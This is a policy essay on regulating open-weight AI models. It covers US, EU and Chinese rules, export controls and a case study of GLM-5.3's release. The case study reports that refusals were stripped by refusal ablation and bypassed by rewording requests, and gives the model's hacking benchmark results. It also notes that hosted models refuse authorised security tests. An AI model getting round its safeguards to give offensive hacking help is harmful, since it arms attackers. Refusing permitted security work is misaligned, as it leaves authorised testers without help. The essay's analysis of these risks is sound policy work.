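On 4 August, US officials reportedly told American AI companies in a closed meeting that the government's testing programme would not cover open-weight models, including Chinese ones. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* also reports that the government had not published the testing framework and might never publish it. The same week, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours of being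 completed.

The exemption leaves open-weight models out of the review, even though nobody can withdraw them once they are released. But it may change little in practice, because Chinese developers had little reason to volunteer for an American review. The government can also download published weights and test them itself. Its testing centre, CAISI, has examined GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

Senators were discussing much stronger powers by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on a draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft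 would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text, and they disagreed about who should test the models.

To work for open weights, such a power would have to apply before the upload and keep the weights private while a court considered the company's challenge. If the company could publish in the meantime, the government might win the case too late to keep the weights private.

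Courts might also object to a licensing system for weights under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building the amendment's protections into any licensing system anyway. That could mean clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge.

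Governments could also hold companies liable after harm occurs. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) asks whether a company would be negligent if it released an open-weight model that later enabled a large attack, and finds no precedent. A duty of care like the one in the Senate draft might give courts a standard to apply. The prospect of paying damages could make a company more careful before a release, but an injured person would still have to show that the model made a difference, which is hard when nobody can see how people use it.

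As of early December 2026, no general federal law required developers to test a model or get permission before publishing its weights. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act. The new version would expand safety incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict. A business leaders' group wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

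### Developers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act already sets binding rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, if a company offers them in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). Amendments in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but left the duties for general-purpose models in place, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) explains.

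Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties only if they let people use, change and share the model without commercial restrictions. A developer who charges companies for a separate commercial licence loses the exemption, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

Identity checks are hard to reconcile with these conditions. Collecting personal data from downloaders counts as making money from the model, unless the developer collects it strictly for security and gains nothing commercially. Even then, turning some applicants away might conflict with the requirement of open access.

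The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for risks that come from the most capable models and could spread widely through society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, or basic calculations. The Commission can designate other models based on criteria such as their size and training data, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*. Providers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

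By a rough calculation, gpt-oss-120b is below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP (the number of calculations used in training). Its training took 2.1 million hours of chip time. If every chip had performed 10^15 calculations a second, roughly the top speed of a common data-centre chip, the total would be about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and chips rarely reach their top speed in training. OpenAI considered the model's dangers serious enough to justify months of computing and outside review, yet the model would not automatically count as a systemic risk under the Act. A limit based on training compute is easy to check, but a model efficient enough to be dangerous with less training can fall below it.

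A voluntary code of practice helps companies comply with the Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, it allows for the difficulty of monitoring open-weight models after release. It encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. This is sensible, although a warning will not influence someone who removes the refusals on purpose.

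### Developers in China

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so China could restrict their supply more effectively than the United States or the EU. On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies to a list of controlled exports. The proposal would ban exports of 14 of them and require a licence for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

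China's proposed export controls include 23 AI technologies. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that these include models that meet technical thresholds, such as 10^26 FLOP of training compute, two trillion weights or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The controls would not apply to access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The public could comment on the proposal until 15 November.

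The draft is less strict about open-source releases. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. A company might therefore need permission to publish its next large model, but its earlier models would stay available.

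Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Licensing Chinese technology abroad is one of the actions that trigger registration. Publishing weights under an open licence could count, since anyone in the world can accept the licence, but ChinaTalk points out that what counts as an export is less clear for a model than for a metal.

Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing can stop the flow of open models, but sees no sign that it is doing so now. Other parts of the Chinese government still promote them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes how Xi Jinping has encouraged open source, while the country's standards body is drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models.

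Size and leaderboard rank are poor substitutes for a worst-case test. GLM-5.3, with 753 billion weights, is well below the two-trillion-weight threshold, though its rank or training compute might still make it subject to the rules. China's commerce ministry says preventing misuse is one of its aims, but officials could refuse a licence for a harmless model to protect Chinese industry. A small model with a dangerous speciality might not need a licence at all.

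### People who modify a model

Under the AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become its provider and take on a provider's duties. The Commission's guidelines, as PYMNTS quotes them, limit this to modifications that cause a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk".

To make this easier to apply, the guidelines compare the compute of the modification with that of the original training. A modifier becomes a provider if:

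compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

According to Freshfields, a modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original compute uses a threshold of one third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) gives two methods for estimating compute, one based on hardware and the other on the model's design.

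Removing refusals takes far too little compute to meet this test. The Financial Times removed them in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The table's figure of 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP is a much higher estimate, based on a full hour on a data-centre chip at top speed.

| Original model | Compute that makes a modifier a provider | How many times more than an hour on one chip |
|---|---|---|
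| gpt-oss-120b | 700,000 hours of chip time | 700,000 |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | About 930,000 |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | About 9,300 |

To reach the threshold for gpt-oss-120b, a person with one chip would have to keep it running for 80 years.

More dangerous changes can also fall far below the Commission's threshold of 33% of the original compute. Retraining the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* on the missing biology, for example, took roughly 0.05% (300 million tokens against 550 billion). The test can identify a company that builds a substantially new model on top of an old one, but not someone who makes an existing model more dangerous with little compute.

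CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the one-third figure as an indicative rule of thumb and treats the significance of the change as the real test. The Commission could therefore argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, even if doing so took little compute. If the argument succeeded, the modifier would have to meet all the duties for a model with systemic risk, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

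Those duties suit a company with a legal department. Most producers of uncensored models in the 10a Labs study had published a single model, and many of them are probably hobbyists whom the Commission would struggle to identify. The duties would make more sense for a business that sells access to an altered frontier model.

The guidelines described here date from July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions guidelines on general-purpose models dated 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the originals. The later date may be an error, but anyone relying on the one-third figure should check whether the Commission has replaced it.

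Mondaq also describes a new EU ban that comes closer to making missing safeguards an offence. It covers AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, but it does not cover text. Companies may not offer a system made to produce such material, or one without reasonable measures to prevent it. They had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Because the AI Act distinguishes a model from a finished system, the ban fits an app or website better than a file of weights.

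No comparable US rule covers refusal removal. The closest was a January 2025 export rule that covered some closed models built on open ones. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule applied to such a model if the extra training took more than the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total. Removing refusals would also have fallen far below this threshold.

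A government could start by requiring people who produce altered copies to label them and name the original model. Honest producers could comply quickly, and hubs could find related copies more easily. People who upload under false names would ignore the rule, but a hub could remove their unlabelled models without judging how dangerous each one is.

### Model hubs

Once a model is public, a government can order a hub in its own country to remove the copies it hosts. The order would achieve little unless it covered the altered model and every compressed copy the hub can trace to that model.

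Many people look for models first on Hugging Face, an American company, so a US removal order would make a model much less convenient to get. It would not bind the Chinese hubs, however. A court might ask whether the order restricts speech, especially if the government wanted to remove every model without refusals rather than a few with proven dangers.

Governments can also require a hub to act on reports or to reduce particular risks. Australia's online safety regulator has already influenced Hugging Face's rules in this way. Such a duty works best where a model's illegal purpose is obvious, as when it is advertised for making ransomware. Hubs would probably remove many lawful models if a law made them liable for anything a user might do with a downloaded model.

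### Which export controls can reach open weights

Export controls govern sending goods, software or technical knowledge to other countries or to foreign citizens. US rules generally don't cover software and technology that anyone can freely obtain, which makes published weights hard to control this way.

In January 2025, the United States created a short-lived rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule excluded open weights, a gap that the essay *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises. It also excluded any closed model trained with less compute than would be needed to match the best open model. Each stronger open release could therefore loosen the control on closed models.

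The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not repeal it (National Law Review, *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*). A new rule formally removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

A new export control would not bring back weights that are already published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026, Lawfare) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* goes further and says they can work only where the chokepoints are physical. Officials can count and locate chips, but they cannot count copies of a file.

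| What the control covers | Can it work? | Position in the United States in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already published | No, because people abroad already have them | No control |
| Weights not yet published | Yes, if the developer obeys the country's law | No general control since November |
| Hosted access | Yes, because the provider can refuse customers | Used against Anthropic in June, on disputed legal grounds |
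| Chips | Partly, because chips are physical but smugglers still move them | Licences required for many exports |
| Rented computing power | Partly, because the company can check its customers | Licences required above a high threshold, on disputed legal grounds |

Export controls on unpublished weights would also come close to a ban on open release. A developer who puts a file on a public website cannot keep foreigners from downloading it. Just Security warns that such controls would destroy open access by forcing developers to check every downloader's identity, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

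The June order to Anthropic covered hosted access. The Commerce Department treated letting a foreigner use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 as an export, even though the weights stayed on Anthropic's computers. The department cited a law on emerging technologies and a rule on foreign military intelligence. Two weeks later it let selected "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards.

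Lawyers doubt that the department had this authority. Mayer Brown (2026) points to a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that it can't already. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says the case shows how poorly rules about moving goods across borders fit services that people use from anywhere. It is even less clear whether the department could use the same reasoning against a company that hosts an altered copy of a published model.

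### Companies that rent out computers or sell hosted access

The rule of 19 November introduced customer checks for rented computing power. It is meant to stop companies from China and certain other countries from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that chip suppliers must ask whether the data centre's customers include such companies, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

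The licence requirement applies once these customers can use computing power above 12 million on the government's scale of processing performance. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, counts for about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. One server with eight H100s can hold a 4-bit copy of GLM-5.3 and reaches only about 1% of the threshold. The rule may slow the training of future Chinese models, but it was not designed to catch a criminal who rents one server to run an altered model.

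The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to advise cloud companies that providing computing power was not an export. In early December Congress was considering stricter chip and remote-access controls in the annual defence bill, which could strengthen the department's legal authority.

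A rule aimed at misuse could instead require companies to verify customers who rent servers large enough to run a frontier-sized model, and to keep records that the police can request with a warrant. The companies would not need to inspect customers' conversations. The rule would not cover small models, which run on laptops, and a determined criminal could evade it by renting a server in another country or using a stolen identity.

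The case for identity checks is stronger at companies that sell hosted access to altered models. Unlike a cloud company, a business such as the Palo Alto startup that sells an altered GLM-5.3 knows which model its customers are using, and it can close an account if someone uses the model for an attack. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes restrictions on open models, also argues that the companies providing access are often best placed to act.

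Such checks would not have to block legitimate security work. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, reports that hosted models regularly refuse security tests even when the tester has written permission, and recommends different levels of access with real accountability.

### Users

A government can also forbid people to use a model. In summer 2026 the White House favoured banning specific Chinese open-weight models over banning all of them, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, which cites the New York Times. The reported reason was national security.

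A ban could keep a suspect model out of government offices and companies that handle sensitive data. It would do little about altered copies, because someone planning a cyberattack is already willing to break a more serious law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the company's statement on open weights that banning legitimate American businesses from using a model does not address misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be among them.

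Restricting Chinese models would burden ordinary users. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, according to one count cited by National Law Review. Some of those customers could switch to an American open model. Just Security argues that if the government restricted American open models as well, much of the world would build on Chinese ones.

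Congress has considered a milder approach, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Publicising the risks can help a hospital choose a model while leaving researchers free to study the others.

### The July letter and the case against restrictions

On 24 July 2026, while the reported bans were in the news, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA, IBM and Hugging Face, published an open letter on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. OpenAI and Google signed later, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, not including Anthropic.

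The letter's signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and that developers cannot control the weights or easily trace modified versions after release. They argue against a ban for several reasons. Attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. Many independent researchers can find and repair weaknesses in an open model, while outsiders may not notice a failure in a closed one. If only a few companies control the best models, a single breach or failure can affect everyone. The signatories also say that open weights lower prices and keep customers from depending on one supplier.

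Some of the letter's argument is well supported. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face used an open-weight model to defend itself, so keeping weights closed does not prevent every disaster. The letter is less convincing on whether defenders benefit more than attackers. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview showed that finding flaws can be much faster than repairing them. Amodei expects the imbalance to be worse in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

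The letter also responds to a proposal to ban open weights, rather than one to test them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but argues that open models should face the same requirements to reduce risk as closed ones. The letter's signatories call for rigorous evaluation but do not say it should be mandatory.

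Many signatories of the open-weights letter profit from open models. NVIDIA sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Google sell access to them through their cloud services. GitHub, Hugging Face and Ollama, where altered copies and the software for using them circulate, also signed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI and Google, which do, joined later. OpenAI's position is hard to interpret because the New York Times reported that it was also lobbying privately for restrictions on Chinese open models.

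### The case for mandatory testing

*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic replied three days after the letter. Anthropic says it has never supported a ban on open weights and considers models without dangerous abilities a public good. It wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological risks and whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

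Anthropic mainly argues that tests can resolve disputes in which each side now relies on assumptions. Developers can publish open models that prove harmless, and the government finds out about any that don't while it can still act.

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, calls this regulatory capture, meaning that a company uses regulation to hold back its competitors. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks believes Anthropic is using fear to get strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed-model companies would benefit from closer scrutiny of open weights. Anthropic does have a conflict of interest, because it sells closed models and faces pressure from cheaper Chinese models.

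The exemption for less capable models reasonably answers part of this criticism. Mishcon de Reya considers it the right structure but says AI companies should not set the thresholds alone. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford to test it. The cost of testing would matter more to a university that modifies someone else's frontier model, so a fair law would have to specify when a modified model needs a new test.

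A single test for open and closed models could also unfairly favor open ones. If testers examined every model as released, an open model could pass because of refusals that users can remove. The law should therefore require a worst-case test for open weights. For a hosted model, testers could reasonably consider the provider's filters and account checks, provided they try to get past them.

The hardest problem is that developers in other countries can publish without taking the test. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons, since an epidemic would threaten it too. Without such an agreement, a US law could stop American developers from publishing a dangerous model first, but Americans could still download one from a foreign developer.

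## The release of GLM-5.3, step by step

The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. No other open-weight model was as good at hacking at the time, and Z.ai had delayed the release because of that ability. It also attached an unusual condition to the licence. Copies without refusals appeared within days.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.ai opens hosted access and promises the weights in about two weeks |
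| 25 August | Z.ai publishes the weights |
| Within days | Other developers publish altered versions |
| September | A startup in Palo Alto starts selling hosted access to an altered version |
| 17 September | The US testing centre CAISI publishes its assessment |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its own tests |
| Early October | Hugging Face removes one altered version and leaves others |
| Late October | The security company Irregular reports further tests |

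### What Z.ai announced

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, so all of its new ability came from post-training. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" during this training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but the model's skill at turning flaws into working attacks grew more than the company had intended.

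The table shows the scores Z.ai published. Baptista and Chen, who covered the announcement for Reuters, compared them with those of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding flaws in code and confirming that they are real | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards a working attack | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
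| ExploitGym | Attack-development tasks completed within six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was much worse at exploiting them. The ExploitGym comparison is rough because, as the Italian company noze explains in *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai adjusted the time limit for the speed of each model it tested, and the scores for the closed models seem to come from elsewhere.

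Z.ai said it would use the two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards. It described three kinds of protection: software that screens risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is in the weights, so the other two apply only when people use the model through Z.ai's service.

The company also planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme. It could not enforce that restriction once the same model's weights were public.

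Z.ai had reason to know this. NIST (2026), the US standards body that includes CAISI, had warned in its July assessment of GLM-5.2 that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist hostile prompts.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons before. Concordia AI has an interest in the matter because it and Z.ai jointly wrote a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models. Even so, delaying the weights was more cautious than publishing them on the first day.

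### What the delay achieved

Z.ai published the weights after an 11-day delay, three days before its own deadline. Paying customers could already use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's API or a subscription that started at $18 a month, so the delay only kept people from altering the model and running it where Z.ai could not monitor them.

Meanwhile, Z.ai and Chinese security teams had used the company's cybersecurity systems to look for flaws in open-source software. According to MyBigPlunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, they found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects and rated 1,097 medium or high in severity. On the day of the announcement, 53 of the 2,436 were public, and Z.ai was keeping the rest confidential while it notified the projects.

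Eleven days was too short for most of those repairs. Anthropic had given defenders a head start of several months with Claude Mythos Preview, but volunteer maintainers still fell far behind. Some projects may have fixed flaws without announcing it, so the 53 public findings are not a count of repairs. From 25 August, anyone with enough computing power could use GLM-5.3 to search for the flaws that remained.

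It is also hard to tell what the extra safety work changed. The model card contains benchmark scores and instructions for running the model, but no results from the security assessments and no worst-case test. Tests of the published version give little sign of strong safeguards. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the technique.

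The announcement gave others some warning. On 17 August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, linked to it and wrote that open-weight models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". A company that took the warning seriously had about a week to install overdue security updates. Z.ai could have given companies more time by waiting longer between the announcement and the release.

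### Whom the licence bound

The licence for GLM-5.3 is almost the same as the MIT licence, a short and very permissive standard text that Z.ai used for GLM-5.2. It explicitly allows people to change, fine-tune, republish and sell the model. Removing the refusals and uploading the result does not breach the licence.

Z.ai added one condition. A company must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if it meets both of these tests:

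- It sells access to models in a way that gives customers meaningful control, for example over the inputs or the training data.
- It and its affiliates had more than $10 billion in revenue over any twelve consecutive months.

High revenue alone does not mean a company needs a review. A large bank that builds GLM-5.3 into a product for its customers needs no review, and neither does a service that only passes requests to a model hosted by someone else. The condition mainly affects the biggest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Google and Alibaba. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out.

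As a safeguard against misuse, the $10 billion revenue threshold covers the wrong companies. The largest cloud providers already have customer accounts, security staff and a reputation to protect. The Palo Alto startup, which could not reliably verify its customers at launch, is very unlikely to meet the threshold. The rule also does not cover hobbyists who publish altered copies.

The clause makes more sense as a commercial measure, since it gives Z.ai influence over the companies best able to undercut its hosted service, though Z.ai may have had both aims. The clause also goes against a recent trend. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, write that many Chinese developers adopted standard permissive licences in 2025, after DeepSeek dropped its custom licence for R1.

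The condition does not apply to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 321 billion weights that Z.ai released under the plain MIT licence. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 times for the full model. The delay may also have been shorter for Flash, because *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Flash's weights as released but the full model's as still due.

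### How the altered copies spread

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that several developers published modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days. Anthropic also made a refusal-ablated version for its tests and put the computing cost at about $4,400. That is more than 20 times what researchers spent in 2023 to suppress the refusals of a 70-billion-weight Meta model, but it is still a small sum for a company or a criminal group, and only one producer has to pay it.

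The official model refused more than 90% of harmful requests in Anthropic's tests. After the alteration, it refused about 3% of one set and 2% of another. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives 6% for the altered GLM-5.3 and 14% for an altered Flash, perhaps because it combines the sets differently. The altered model lost little ability and did about as well as the original on general science.

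Young had found similarly small losses in models with up to about 32 billion weights, and GLM-5.3 is more than 20 times as large. But Anthropic has more expertise than most people who make these copies, so other people's copies may be worse.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle. Tom's Hardware points out that the full model needs an enormous amount of computing power to run at a useful speed. Even Flash needs about 161 GB of memory at 4 bits per weight, far more than a gaming computer has. People without the hardware could pay for the Palo Alto startup's hosted version instead.

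Despite this obstacle, one set of compressed copies of the full model had 74,544 downloads by 2 September, eight days after the release, noze reports. Hugging Face later listed 37 compressed versions on the model's page. Most of these probably kept the model's refusals, so they are evidence that people wanted to run GLM-5.3 on cheaper hardware, not that they wanted to remove its safeguards. But a version altered to remove refusals can be compressed in the same way.

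### How capable the model turned out to be

CAISI published its assessment about three weeks after the weights became public. The US pre-release testing programme reportedly excludes open-weight models. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the US frontier. That frontier included models available only to vetted users, as Kumari notes, so the public first got access to some of these abilities through GLM-5.3.

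Epoch AI estimates a wider gap. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models but finds that closed models had reached its level six to seven months earlier. Both estimates fall within the four to seven months that the UK AI Security Institute had estimated for the earlier models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The difference matters to anyone who plans to use the gap for repairs, because the shorter estimate leaves about two months less.

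Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, which contains 41 tasks based on flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12.2%. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410, or 13.7%. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, and chance alone could easily produce it:

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(2 × 0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 410) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

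This calculation treats the attempts as independent. The true margin is probably larger, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

Anthropic and Z.ai scored the same benchmark differently, so their results of 12.2% and 54.4% are not directly comparable. Z.ai gave credit for partial progress and combined the best results of several runs, while Anthropic counted only complete attacks. Anthropic also used the older Mythos Preview for comparison, while Z.ai used Mythos 5.

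In a second Anthropic test, with 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos on 6%. Three open-weight models that people could already download, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, succeeded on none. Four successes are too few for a precise comparison, but they suggest that GLM-5.3 is more capable at these tasks than those three models.

Anthropic also measured how much human work an attack required. In one experiment, a researcher gave Flash public information about two known browser flaws. The model combined the flaws into a working attack in eight hours for $20.40, and the researcher spent 20 minutes on it. In another experiment, the full model found previously unknown browser flaws and built an attack from them. This took about a day and less than an hour of human attention. Anthropic reported those flaws to the browser's maintainer.

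Irregular's results are more mixed. Its researchers tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. The model completed three of the attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar test.

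Irregular also found that code GLM-5.3 had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful flaw-finding runs the researchers examined, as Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports. High scores on well-known open-source software may therefore overstate how well the model would do on a company's private code. The model also kept reproducing memorised code after the researchers told it not to, which is a reason for defenders to supervise it closely.

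### How much weight the findings deserve

Anthropic sells closed models and was preparing to go public, so it had an interest in showing that a free competitor is dangerous. But readers do not have to trust Anthropic to accept its main finding, because CAISI reached a broadly similar conclusion, Irregular found no stronger open-weight model, and Z.ai's own scores show the same jump from GLM-5.2.

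Anthropic's comparison of safeguards is less informative. The company reports that the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against its own protected Claude models, which is useful to a customer choosing between hosted services. But nobody outside Anthropic can edit Claude's weights, so the result does not show that Claude's refusals would be any harder to remove if its weights were published.

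Refusals may also have protected people less than you might think from the debate over altered copies. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests. In Anthropic's tests, it refused a plainly malicious request, but after one simple change to the request it helped 64% of the time. Removing the refusals raised that figure to 100%. Releasing a model with this hacking ability therefore helped attackers more than the later removal of its refusals did, at least those who know how to reword a request.

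Anthropic and Irregular ran their tests in isolated or simulated environments, so the results don't show that anyone has used GLM-5.3 in a real attack. Anthropic's statement that such models have reached malicious users concerns access, not use. A lack of confirmed cases after three months is only weak evidence that there were none, since misuse of private copies is hard to trace.

Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's findings. In August, to support its argument about small security teams, it had promised to audit selected open-source projects and give them access to the model for defensive work. It could have done much of this through hosted access, except for organisations that cannot send confidential code to an outside company.

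### What a different release would have changed

Z.ai could not reasonably argue that an equally dangerous open-weight model was already available. Kimi K3 scored about the same as GLM-5.3 on a general index of ability, but when US and UK government institutes tested it in July, it did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this result as a sign that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. The result was reassuring about Kimi K3, but it did not hold for the next leading model, GLM-5.3, which achieved 50 complete attacks.

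A longer period of hosted access would probably have made the most difference. Barry still ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in November, so a three-month delay would have kept its full abilities out of private hands for most of that time. Maintainers could have worked through more of the 2,436 flaws. Attackers could have tried the hosted service too, so the benefit would have depended on Z.ai's filters working better than the model's refusals did. Defenders who needed private copies would have had to wait, unless Z.ai gave the weights to a few of them.

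Publishing only the smaller model, Flash, would have helped less than you might expect from its size. Flash needs less than half the memory of the full model, and Anthropic used it in its $20.40 experiment. Z.ai would have needed to test Flash separately and might have had to delay it too.

Z.ai could have trained a second version without the tasks that rewarded finding security flaws, published that version and offered the stronger one only as a hosted service. Many developers don't have this option, but Z.ai did because the new skills came from post-training. Nobody knows how well this would have worked. Some hacking skill comes with general programming skill, and the public version might have been worse at programming. But an attacker who wanted to restore the missing skills would have had to build a large set of training tasks, which is much harder than removing refusals.

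A different licence would have achieved less than any of these, though it could still have influenced businesses. If Z.ai had required every company selling access to GLM-5.3, whatever its revenue, to verify its customers, the condition would have covered the Palo Alto startup and given Z.ai grounds for a legal notice.
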